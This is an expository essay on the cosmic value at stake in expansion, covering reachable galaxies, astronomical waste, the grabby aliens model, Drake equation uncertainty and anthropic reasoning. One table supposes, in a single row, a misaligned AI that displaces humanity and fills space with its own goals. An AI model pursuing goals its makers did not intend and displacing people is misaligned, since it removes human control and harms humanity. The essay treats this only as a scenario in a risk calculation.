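# Alien civilizations and the cosmic value that one civilization's choices lose or destroy

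## What does a civilization give up by staying home?

A technological civilization could in principle settle other stars, and then other galaxies, by sending out self-copying machines. A small group of philosophers and physicists has tried to work out how much matter, energy and life such an expansion could involve. But the technologies that large-scale settlement would need, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI), might also destroy the civilization that builds them. One way to avoid that danger is permanent restraint, which means giving up those technologies for good and staying on Earth. A civilization that does this gives up the value of whatever it would have made of the places it never goes to, minus the value of whatever happens in those places anyway.

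### How much is in reach

Space is expanding and carrying distant galaxies away from Earth, and the more distant ones recede faster. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* why this limits how far anything can travel. On an imaginary grid that stretches with space, each galaxy keeps its place. Light always moves at the same speed, but the squares keep growing, so a ray of light crosses fewer of them each year. If the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, the ray will never get past a certain point on the grid, however long it travels. Measured on the grid at its present size, light that set out at the Big Bang can cover at most 62.9 billion light years. It has already covered 46.4 billion, which is the radius of the observable universe. Anything setting out today can cover at most the remaining 16.5 billion.

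Cubing the ratio of the two radii shows that a signal from Earth can still reach about 4.5% of the observable universe by volume. Ord estimates that this region contains roughly 20 billion galaxies and between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. The reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that probes leaving Earth now could ever get to, is smaller because probes travel more slowly than light. A probe that maintains half the speed of light can travel half as far as the signal, and so can reach an eighth of the volume. At a tenth of light speed, it can reach a thousandth of the volume.

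A civilization loses little by delaying expansion, but a great deal by never expanding. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, which is one part in five billion of the reachable total. By Ord's estimates, waiting a million years loses 0.02% of the galaxies and waiting a billion years loses about 20%. Only after some 150 billion years would a civilization be confined to the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together. A civilization that pauses for a few thousand years to make its technology safer therefore gives up almost nothing on this scale.

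These numbers are based on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Physicists describe dark energy by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. Ord points out that any constant value between −1 and −1/3 still leaves a finite reach. If *w* is above −1/3, there is no limit, and a probe could reach arbitrarily many galaxies. If *w* is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

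Recent surveys provide some evidence that *w* is changing, but it falls well short of the five sigma that physicists usually want before announcing a discovery. *Supernovae Unite* (Tucker 2026) combined data on 2,884 supernovae with other measurements and found a preference for changing dark energy of 2.5 or 3.1 sigma, depending on the statistical method, with only weak support from a Bayesian comparison. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), an analysis of the full Dark Energy Survey, found a preference of 2.3 to 3.2 sigma, depending on which data are left out. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) reports that dropping 194 nearby supernovae from an earlier fit removed nearly all of the preference, although newer galaxy data somewhat favor changing dark energy even without supernovae.

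If the change is real, it could drastically affect how far a civilization can reach. Tucker's best fit has *w* at about −0.86 today and rising. If that trend continued, which is not guaranteed, *w* would pass −1/3 before cosmic distances had doubled, and the 16.5-billion-light-year limit would disappear. Wang and Mota (2025), in *Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?*, dispute that the signal is robust, but they also read the data as pointing to a far future in which matter dominates, which would remove the limit too. Gialamas considers the possibility that expansion reverses and the universe collapses. His model gives this a probability of 93.8%, but the figure depends on one assumed form of dark energy and on his starting assumptions. The single best-fitting version of the model does not collapse, and the result gives no date for the reversal. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy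 could be fading*, calls collapse a remote possibility, which seems the fairer description for now. The 16.5-billion-light-year limit remains the best working figure. Ord adds that even unlimited reach would probably not bring unlimited territory, because a civilization that could travel forever would eventually meet others on every side.

### Whether probes could get there

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ask whether known physics allows a civilization to settle all of this. They assume that humans will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and automate any task they can perform. Machines would first dismantle Mercury and turn about half of it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Early collectors power the mining for later ones, so growth is exponential and the job takes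 about 31 years. The swarm then powers fixed launchers that fire probes at distant galaxies, with no stops on the way. Each probe carries a rocket for braking and a "replicator" that builds copies of itself on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg take 30 grams as a plausible mass for the replicator, partly by comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a tree.

The type of braking rocket sets the speed:

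| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of probe | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Time the swarm needs to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |

Their galaxy counts are lower than Ord's because they count only bright galaxies and assume the probes coast, which means cosmic expansion gradually slows them. A coasting probe launched at half the speed of light gets only about half as far as one that keeps re-accelerating.

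The tiny replicator is speculative, but the argument does not need it. With a 500-tonne replicator, close to a design that an engineer published in 1980, the launches would use the swarm's whole output for roughly 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale. Rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust are more worrying, and Armstrong and Sandberg name them as the weakest parts of the design. A grain of dust can destroy a probe at these speeds, and the number of probes needed for one to survive rises exponentially with the amount of dust. At 99% of light speed, they estimate that about 31 probes are needed per galaxy, which they round up to 40. Ten times as much dust would raise that to hundreds of trillions, unless engineers found a way to shield the probes. The argument therefore shows that no known law forbids intergalactic settlement and that energy is unlikely to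 be the obstacle, but it gives much weaker support for estimates of how fast, and therefore how far, real probes would go.

### Astronomical waste

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) bases a moral argument on the size of the accessible universe. Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, our local group of galaxy clusters, which has about $10^{13}$ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than $10^{13}$ potential human lives. He estimated that the loss would be about $10^{29}$ lives per second if civilizations ran minds on computers instead. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* cites Bostrom's later estimates that the whole future could hold at least $10^{35}$ human lives, or $10^{58}$ if digital people are possible.

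Bostrom concluded that anyone who cares about total well-being should care far more about whether expansion ever happens than about when, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can influence lasts years or decades. He calculated that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Strictly, "astronomical waste" means the value lost through delay, but according to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, authors often use the phrase for the much larger loss when expansion fails altogether.

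Permanent restraint belongs with the larger loss. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A civilization that gives up the rest of the universe for good has curtailed its potential about as drastically as a surviving civilization can. His argument favours caution only if that caution eventually leads to settlement.

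### What a choice changes

Bostrom's totals measure what a settled universe would contain. Evaluating a decision requires its counterfactual value, which is what the world contains because of the choice minus what it would have contained otherwise. Suppose a baker sells 100 loaves a week from the only available spot in a market. If she leaves and the spot stays empty, the town loses 100 loaves a week. If another baker takes it over and sells 70, the town loses 30. If she instead hands the spot to someone who fills it with empty crates and never leaves, the town loses her 100 loaves and the chance of the other baker's 70.

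The galaxies within reach of Earth resemble the pitch, and four outcomes cover most of what could happen to them from Earth's side.

| Outcome | On Earth | In the space that Earth could have settled | Value if nobody else exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent restraint | Humanity survives | Nothing from Earth arrives | *e* |
| Good expansion | Humanity or its chosen successors flourish | They settle it and use it well | *Sh* |
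| Extinction without a successor | Humanity dies out | Nothing from Earth arrives | 0 |
| Expanding misaligned AI | An AI with goals its makers did not intend displaces humanity | The AI fills it | Taken here as 0 |

Here *e* is the total value of a civilization that stays on Earth. *S* is Earth's share, the part of the reachable universe that expansion from Earth would get to before anyone else, and *h* is the value per unit of space in a good future that humans began. If there are no other civilizations, *S* is the whole reachable universe, and the two catastrophes are equally bad as long as the AI's activities are neither good nor bad in themselves. If there are others, the two are no longer equally bad, because extinction leaves Earth's share free for another civilization to use, while the AI fills it with its own activities.

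### The break-even probability in an empty universe

Let *p* be the probability that going ahead ends in catastrophe. Going ahead then has an expected value of $(1-p)Sh$, since catastrophe contributes nothing, and permanent restraint has the value *e*. The break-even probability *p\** is the one at which the two are equal:

$$(1-p^*)\,Sh = e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^* = 1-\frac{e}{Sh}.$$

Below *p\**, going ahead has the higher expected value. Above it, restraint does.

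If Earth supports ten billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives a century, there will be about $10^{17}$ lives in total. Dividing this by the lower of Bostrom's two totals, $10^{35}$, gives $e/(Sh) = 10^{-18}$, so *p\** is below 1 by one part in a billion billion. On this calculation, a civilization should go ahead even if it were 99.9999% sure of destroying itself. Most people will take that as a sign that something has gone wrong, and the error could be in at least two places.

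The calculation assumes that value is proportional to resources, so that a billion settled galaxies are a billion times as good as one. The result depends almost entirely on this assumption. If value rose only with the logarithm of the number of lives, the ratio would be 17 to 35 instead of 1 to $10^{18}$, and *p\** would drop to about one half. Bostrom replies that value need not be perfectly proportional, as long as some significant component of it keeps adding up, even if others, such as diversity, level off. He also grants that people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway need not accept the argument as it stands. For them, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, and expansion matters mainly if people alive today survive to enjoy it.

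The other assumption is that one should choose by expected value, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a weaker rule, stochastic dominance, under which one option is better than another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. This rule does not rank either option above the other in the bare choice above, because restraint is surer to deliver a modest amount of value but only going ahead has any chance of delivering an immense amount. Uncertainty about how much value the rest of the universe holds can bring the two rules' rankings closer together, which is a large part of the paper's argument. Neither dispute is settled, so the formula is best read as showing what follows if one accepts both assumptions.

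Such a person still has to drop the assumption that the universe is otherwise empty. Bostrom noted in a footnote that the larger the region one considers, the less sure one can be that nobody else will have settled much of it by the time humans arrive. On Ord's figures, a civilization starting out today from anywhere within 33 billion light years of Earth could affect some place that Earth could also affect. That sphere has eight times the volume of the one within Earth's own reach. The "grabby aliens" model and its rivals address whether any such civilizations exist and how far away they are.

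Other civilizations could affect both the size of Earth's share and what would happen to it if nothing ever spread from Earth. The size of the share has little effect on the break-even probability *p\**. If neighbours cut *S* to a millionth of the reachable universe, the shortfall of *p\** from 1 would grow from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-12}$, and the advice would stay the same. What would happen to the share matters much more, because any good that others would do there adds to the value of restraint. If they would settle most of it and use it about as well as humans would, humans would give up only the rest by staying home, and *p\** could be far below 1.

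## How does the grabby aliens model locate other civilizations?

Nobody has detected another civilization, so estimates of where others are must rest on indirect evidence. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues base their estimates on the timing of events in Earth's history, when humans appeared, and the absence of visible alien engineering. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls expanding civilizations "grabby". In the model, grabby civilizations spread at a steady speed, visibly change the space they take, and keep it unless another grabby civilization displaces them. Quiet civilizations do not spread, do not last, or leave nothing to see.

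### The hard-steps power law

The argument begins with how long intelligent life takes to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared on Earth roughly halfway through the sun's ten-billion-year life. He saw no reason for the pace of evolution to match the life of a star, so he expected intelligence to typically take either much less or much more than ten billion years to evolve. If it typically took much less, humans should have appeared long ago, so Carter concluded that it takes much more. If he is right, most planets never produce intelligent life, and the few that do tend to take a large part of the time available to them.

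Carter put the difficulty down to a small number of "hard steps", stages whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose a step takes 100 billion years on average and a planet has 5 billion. The chance that the step happens in time is about 5%. For *n* such steps, with average waiting times $a_1$ to $a_n$, the chance that all of them happen in the right order within a time *T* is approximately

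$$P \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\;a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}.$$

Nobody knows the waiting times, but they cancel out when one compares two similar planets, which leaves only $T^n$. If *n* is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has $10^6$ times the chance of producing a civilization. With a single hard step it would have only ten times the chance. (The formula holds as long as the chance stays small.)

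The model also predicts when the steps happen. On the rare planets that complete every step, each hard step takes about $T/(n+1)$ on average, however hard it is, and about the same amount of time remains at the end. This is because a step that would normally take a trillion years can only be part of a successful history if it happens quickly. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to turn cancerous, and the timing of cancers does follow a power law.

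### Counting Earth's hard steps

Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from two periods within Earth's habitable window, which they take to be about 5.4 billion years long. The first is the roughly 1.1 billion years left before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life. Setting $5.4/(n+1)$ equal to 1.1 gives 3.9 steps. The second is the roughly 0.4 billion years between Earth becoming habitable and life first appearing. The same calculation gives 12.5 steps for this period, with a range of 5.7 to 26 because it is uncertain when life appeared. They use 6 as a cautious middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

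These estimates are rough because, in the model, a single gap varies nearly as much as its own average, so two gaps constrain *n* only weakly. The 0.4-billion-year gap also counts only if the origin of life was a hard step. If life starts easily wherever it can, the early date is expected and only the lower estimate remains. *n* would be higher if some hard steps happened before Earth formed, on a planet from which life spread here, or if some still lie between humans today and a civilization able to expand.

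A more basic objection is that there may have been no hard steps at all. Mills, Macalady and colleagues make this case in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in a journal in February 2025), which considers the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animals and humans. These steps are thought improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but a step may have happened several times and left one surviving line of descendants. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures, independently of the event that gave plants theirs. Biologists know of three such species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice. The first lineage to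 make a step may also crowd out later ones, or change the planet so that the step can no longer happen.

Geologists can name several things that could have delayed humans, above all oxygen, although Carter had found it hard to think of any. Mills and colleagues estimate that people need at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live anywhere long-term, and Earth's air did not reliably reach that until about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the planet's history. On this view, humans arrived late because Earth took a long time to develop the conditions they needed. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

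Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts much of the geology and keeps the hard steps. In his version, a hard step such as oxygen-producing photosynthesis starts a slow transformation of the planet, and the next step has to wait for it. If the waits add up to Δ and the planet stays habitable for $t_h$, the last step comes on average at

$$\langle t_n\rangle = \frac{n\,t_h + \Delta}{n+1}.$$

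Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years. With no delays, that timing fits four hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit is between two and three, one of which is the appearance of humans. Watson also proposes testing for hard steps by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres made by life on planets around other stars. Astronomers should find almost none if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, but if there are no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common on planets where life begins and lasts long enough.

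A power of 2 or 3 weakens the grabby aliens argument without removing it. If there are no hard steps, the power law no longer applies, and the puzzle Hanson bases on it mostly disappears. But the empty sky is then harder to explain, because civilizations would be likely on any planet that went through the right changes. Either few planets go through those changes or very few civilizations expand.

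### Why humans look early

About 95% of stars will outlast the sun, some by a factor of two thousand. Most of these are small, dim stars called red dwarfs. Under the power law with *n* = 6, a planet that stays habitable a thousand times as long as Earth has $10^{18}$ times the chance of producing a civilization. If planets around these long-lived stars stay habitable for as long as the stars shine, nearly all civilizations should appear trillions of years from now, and humans, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, are strangely early.

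Hanson and colleagues check this by combining the rate at which habitable stars form, the range of planet lifetimes and the power law. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the earliest 1% of arrivals for any power *n* above 1.5. Shorter lifetimes make humans look less early. With *n* = 6 and no planet habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans could arrive after as many as 10.6% of all civilizations. With *n* = 2 and a limit of 20 billion years, the figure is at most 12.4%. Humans would still be early in these cases, but a one-in-eight coincidence is weak support for a theory of the cosmos.

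Much therefore depends on whether planets around red dwarfs are habitable. These planets tend to keep one face permanently towards the star, suffer strong flares and may lose their atmospheres early. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule out red dwarfs only if advanced life has to follow a path close to Earth's. Life on ocean worlds, for instance, might avoid most of them. But low habitability can also cancel the advantage of a star's long life. In the discussion around Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Hanson says the chance of success depends on the product of a planet's living volume, its metabolism per unit of volume and the length of its window, raised to the power *n*. A planet with ten times Earth's window and a tenth of its biological activity therefore has no advantage over Earth.

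### The deadline

Expanding civilizations would explain the early date. Suppose they will fill the universe within the next few billion years, and that no independent civilization can arise in space they have taken. Independent civilizations must then arise before that deadline, so most of the trillions of years that red dwarfs offer are unusable, and a date of 13.8 billion years is ordinary. The main advantage of this explanation over theories that rule out red dwarfs one problem at a time is that it applies to any kind of life. But those theories could also explain the early date, as could a small *n*, so the date is evidence for expanding civilizations only to the extent that these other explanations are unlikely.

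The physicist S. Jay Olson had already worked out most of the machinery. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treats expansion like the growth of bubbles in boiling water. Civilizations appear at random places and spread outwards as spheres until the spheres fill all of space. Let *f(t′)* be the rate at which they appear per unit of volume, and *V(t′, t)* the volume that one born at *t′* has filled by time *t*. With one type of civilization, the fraction of space still empty is

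$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t f(t')\,V(t',t)\,dt'\right).$$

The integral is the average number of civilizations that would have reached a randomly chosen place by time *t*, ignoring any overlap. If that number is 1, about 37% of space is still empty.

*Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds* (Olson 2017) uses humanity's arrival date to estimate how often expanding civilizations appear. If civilizations stay at home, making them ten times as common doesn't change the spread of arrival dates, so humanity's date can't be used to estimate their number. If they expand, a higher birth rate fills space sooner and prevents later civilizations from arising, so one can look for the birth rate that makes humanity's date typical. Evidence that the early universe was more dangerous for life then raises the estimated number of visible civilizations, because a higher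 birth rate is needed to keep humanity's date typical. The estimate depends on the assumption that humans are typical.

Hanson and colleagues use a simpler version of Olson's approach. Olson calculated the birth rate of civilizations from star formation, the build-up of heavy elements and a window for life to evolve, and he tested versions with mass extinctions. Hanson's model replaces all of this with a power of time. Olson's first model could also include several types of civilization with different speeds, and a delay between the arrival of probes and any visible change, whereas Hanson's has one speed and no delay. These simplifications leave only three parameters, and data can constrain each to within about a factor of four.

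The two approaches differ on whether humanity's arrival date is surprising. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, assumes that civilizations arise between 4.5 and 6 billion years after their planet forms. Even with no expansion, the average arrival date is then 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, with a standard deviation of 5.3 billion, so humans are slightly early but unremarkable. Their date is surprising only if one assumes the hard-steps power law and long-lived planets.

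### Three parameters and what fixes them

| Parameter | Observation that fixes it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power *n*: how steeply births rise with time | Timing of events in Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Birth rate: how soon civilizations start to appear in numbers | Humanity's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang | Within about a factor of two, for powers of 3 or more |
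| Expansion speed | No alien territory visible in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

Hanson and colleagues estimate the birth rate of expanding civilizations by treating today's date as a random draw from those civilizations' birth dates. Humanity has not expanded and may never do so, but they argue that this does not matter as long as humanity has some chance of starting to expand within about ten million years. They compare this to someone judging a strange planet's gravity by how high they could jump, which works just as well if the person never jumps.

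A simulation then scatters possible births of civilizations at random through a box of space, with dates that follow the power law. Starting with the earliest, it removes every birth that falls inside territory an earlier civilization has already taken. The remaining births form one possible history of the universe. Changing the expansion speed only rescales the distances in this history, and changing the birth rate only rescales its times and distances, so a few sets of runs cover every case. Positions are measured on a grid that stretches with space. Each civilization's frontier crosses this grid at a constant speed because settlers stop, build from local materials and set off again.

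The model makes the strong assumption that all civilizations expand at the same speed. Hanson and colleagues defend it by arguing that competition would favour the fastest settlers and that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. If technology has a common limit, most civilizations might end up near it. Olson makes the same assumption but calls it debatable, and expects that a mixture of rare fast civilizations and common slow ones would change his results substantially.

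The speed estimate depends on a selection effect. Imagine a civilization that began expanding a billion years ago at half the speed of light. Leaving aside the expansion of space, its light has travelled a billion light years and its frontier 500 million. Anyone between those two distances can see it coming. Anyone closer is already inside its territory and could not have arisen there as an independent civilization. The outer shell, from which one can see it and still be free of it, makes up a fraction

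$$1-\left(\frac{s}{c}\right)^3$$

of the volume its light has reached, where *s* is the frontier's speed and *c* the speed of light. At half the speed of light this is 88%. At 90% it is 27%, and at 99% only 3%. Slow civilizations should therefore be visible to most of those who have not yet met them, while fast ones arrive soon after their light.

Olson calculated how many expanding civilizations an astronomer on Earth should be able to see with unlimited telescopes. These are his results for the baseline birth rate, with no mass extinctions:

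| Humanity's arrival date | 10% of light speed | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 35 | 4.3 | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| One standard deviation late | 450 | 56 | 3.2 | 0.17 |
| Two standard deviations late | 1,700 | 210 | 12 | 0.61 |

An empty sky is very unlikely in the left-hand columns and unsurprising in the right-hand ones. In Hanson's simulations, too, it is strong evidence against speeds below about a third of the speed of light. It is much weaker evidence on whether the true speed is 60% or 95% of light speed, so estimates of how far rivals could get should consider both. It also cannot show that expanding civilizations exist, because an empty universe would look the same. It suggests only that they are fast if they exist, and the case that they exist has to come from the earliness argument.

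### What the model predicts

With these parameters, expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and a civilization that set out from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The galaxy counts assume that civilizations stop where they meet and keep the galaxies they hold.

The time until a civilization meets a neighbour depends on the model's power and expansion speed. With a power of 6 and half the speed of light, the middle half of simulated civilizations wait 0.49 to 2.2 billion years. With a power of 12 and three-quarters of the speed of light, they wait 0.19 to 0.88 billion years. At the paper's galaxy density, a territory of 30 million galaxies has the same volume as a sphere 1.5 billion light years in radius. That is less than a thousandth of the volume that a light signal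 leaving Earth today could cover, so in this model neighbours stop a civilization long before the expansion of space does.

The simulations leave out the recent acceleration of that expansion. Hanson and colleagues estimate that this omission makes the effective power about three times too low. A higher power would bring births closer together in time, so territories would be smaller and meetings earlier. The power law is also a poor approximation if humanity is among the first expanding civilizations to appear, because most births then come after the peak in habitable star formation. The model is therefore least reliable in these cases, which have the longest waits and the largest territories.

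The model can also be used to estimate how common quiet civilizations are. Suppose that one civilization in *R* goes on to expand. At a power of 6, *R* has to be above 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in the Milky Way. If quiet civilizations last a million years, *R* has to be above ten million for us to expect one there now. Anyone who gives humanity a decent chance of expanding must accept a small *R*, and so should expect that the Milky Way has never held another civilization.

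In a blog post, *Beware Cosmic Errors*, Hanson rounds the main result to one expanding civilization per million galaxies and a meeting in about a billion years, and lists ways it could be wrong. Humanity's remaining evolution, or long-distance travel, may be much harder than it looks. Disasters may also wipe out life across vast regions far more often than anyone suspects, and erase the evidence. These errors would mean fewer civilizations near Earth, but most of them would also limit humanity's own expansion. For example, if travel between galaxies is impossible, humans give up no distant galaxies by staying home.

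### Expansion that nobody can see

The speed estimate fails if astronomers have been looking at alien territory without recognising it. Hanson and colleagues argue that the rest of the model still holds in that case, as long as humans would notice being *inside* such a territory, but expansion could be much slower. Astronomers might then find faint circular borders across the sky where occupied space meets empty space.

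In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, independent researcher Ivliev (2026) gives reasons to expect expansion to be hard to see. Ivliev imagines civilizations that spread through small automated probes carrying archives, instruments and biological material. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as a square kilometre of solar collectors in space gathers in a few hours, and the probe could cross the galaxy in ten million years. A cautious civilization would limit how far its probes copy themselves and would have little reason to enclose stars or give off detectable waste heat, so searches for galaxy-wide engineering would miss it. The paper is a conceptual argument with rough estimates and no simulation, so it shows that quiet expansion is possible but not how common it would be. Ivliev also thinks that a single old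 civilization of this kind within range should have left probes in or near the Solar System. Nobody has found any, though few people have looked, and Ivliev takes this as a sign that no such civilization arose close enough to reach Earth.

The model also assumes that no new civilizations arise in space that a grabby civilization already controls. Hanson's group grants that a grabby civilization might let others develop there, but doesn't count these latecomers because they would plainly see that they were in controlled space. This assumption rules out the "zoo hypothesis", in which an older civilization controls the region around Earth and hides the fact. If that hypothesis were true, the date of humanity's appearance would not be a random sample of the dates when civilizations arise in unclaimed space, and the estimate of their birth rate would have no basis.

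Ivliev's probes raise a similar difficulty for the deadline. A thin network of archives and observatories that leaves most matter untouched need not stop new civilizations from evolving, so it would not explain why humans are early. It would also leave most of the space open for others to use. The civilizations that matter to what Earth gives up by staying home are those that use most of what they reach. They would also find it hardest to stay hidden.

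## Why do estimates of the number of expanding civilizations disagree?

In the grabby aliens model, a civilization leaving Earth would meet another in about a billion years. Using much the same astronomy, some researchers conclude that we are probably alone in the observable universe, while others conclude that it contains thousands of expanding civilizations. The researchers disagree mainly about how to account for our ignorance of the origin of life and what to infer from the fact that humans exist.

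### How ignorance multiplies

Estimates for the Milky Way usually start from the Drake equation. It multiplies the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fraction of these planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, the fraction of those that develop detectable technology, and the number of years a detectable civilization lasts. The product, *N*, is the expected number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. People tend to enter one best guess for each factor and often get a large number. The conflict between such estimates and the lack of any observed sign of alien civilizations is called the Fermi paradox.

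*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each uncertain factor. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises at a given star, and all anyone knows about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is $3.7\times10^{-44}$. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, 21% of simulated galaxies are empty, because a few low draws are enough to make the whole product tiny.

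They then did this with the real equation. When they drew each factor from the published estimates, they found a 30% chance that *N* is below one, which they treat as the chance that humans are alone in the galaxy, and a 10% chance that humans are alone in the observable universe. When they used ranges based on their own reading of the science, the figures were 52% and 38%. This second distribution has a median of 0.32 civilizations per galaxy, but its mean is 27 million because some of the possible galaxies are extremely crowded.

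The most uncertain factor is how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues model the origin of life as a random chemical event with a rate per year and per unit volume of suitable chemistry. The time available is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude and the volume by at least twenty. The rate could be uncertain by far more, because the time needed to find a molecule by random search grows exponentially with the molecule's size. They use a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet.

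The result depends mainly on this choice. With every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the chance that the observable universe contains no other civilization is still 32%. Someone who thought that chemistry already fixed the rate to within a few orders of magnitude of that centre would again expect a crowded galaxy and face the paradox. Such confidence is hard to justify with only one known example of life. But the figure of 50 is a judgement, and the 38% depends on it.

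The absence of any sign of aliens raises the estimated chance that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe to between 39% and 85%, depending on which observations one counts. Nearly all of the change is in the estimate of how often life begins, because that estimate is the most uncertain. The median estimate of how long a civilization lasts falls by half at most. Sandberg and colleagues therefore see the empty sky as evidence that life is rare, and as very weak evidence that humans will soon die out.

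### What one's own existence shows

None of these figures accounts for the fact that someone had to exist to calculate them. Philosophers disagree about how to do this, and the choice of method can change the estimate from a universe that is probably empty to one that is almost certainly crowded.

A simple example has two possible worlds that are equally likely at the outset. In the sparse world, only one young civilization (one that has not yet expanded) arises. It sees what humans see, which is an empty sky 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. In the crowded world, 100 young civilizations arise. Ten of them see what humans see, and the other 90 arise later or in different surroundings. All young civilizations have the same number of people.

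Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. The crowded world has ten times as many such observers as the sparse world, so its probability rises to 10/11. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if randomly chosen from the observers of one's kind who actually exist. Every young civilization in the sparse world finds what humans find, but only a tenth do in the crowded world, so the crowded world's probability falls to 1/11.

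SSA leaves open who counts as one's kind, which philosophers call the reference class. Suppose that in the crowded world some civilizations expand and eventually have as many people as a million young ones. The results are then:

| Rule | Weight of sparse world | Weight of crowded world | Probability of crowded world |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| SSA, counting young civilizations | 1 | 10/100 | 9% |
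| SSA, counting settlers as well | 1 | 10/1,000,100 | 0.001% |
| SSA, counting only observers who find exactly what humans find | 1 | 10/10 | 50% |

Under anthropic decision theory (ADT), which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2011, everyone in humanity's position keeps the original even odds between the two worlds and picks the policy that would be best if all of them followed it. Suppose a policy gives each civilization that follows it one unit of welfare in the crowded world but takes away three in the sparse one. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, compares a total gain of ten with a loss of three and accepts. An average utilitarian, who wants the highest average, divides the gain of ten among 100 civilizations, compares the resulting 0.1 with the loss of three, and refuses. The two agree about every probability, but the total utilitarian acts like a believer in SIA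 and the average utilitarian like a believer in SSA.

SSA can favour expanding civilizations, but only if a great many civilizations would otherwise arise after ours. For example, if nobody ever expanded, ten civilizations like ours might be followed by 990 more around red dwarfs, trillions of years later. Only 1% of young civilizations would then observe what humans observe. If expanding civilizations prevented 900 of the late ones from arising, the share would be 10%, and SSA would favour the world with expansion by ten to one. Hanson's argument from humanity's early date has this form.

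### How crowded SIA lets the universe be

SIA has a reputation for implying enormous numbers of aliens, but its effect on the *expected* number is often modest. If *p* is the chance that a planet produces a civilization, SIA multiplies the probability of each value of *p* by *p* itself. If the original distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new mean is

$$\mu\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right).$$

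In the 2018 distribution, life begins either on almost every habitable planet or on almost none, with about even odds. The self-indication assumption (SIA) almost rules out the second possibility, which doubles the mean fraction of habitable planets where life begins. The chance that life becomes intelligent ranges from 0.001 to 1, with each order of magnitude equally likely. SIA gives more weight to higher values in this range, which raises the mean by a factor of about 3.5. The two changes together raise the expected number of civilizations per planet about sevenfold, which is small compared with uncertainties of 50 orders of magnitude.

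The average changes only sevenfold because cases with many civilizations already dominated it. But the chance that the observable universe is otherwise empty falls from 38% to nearly zero, because the cases in which life almost never begins lose almost all their probability.

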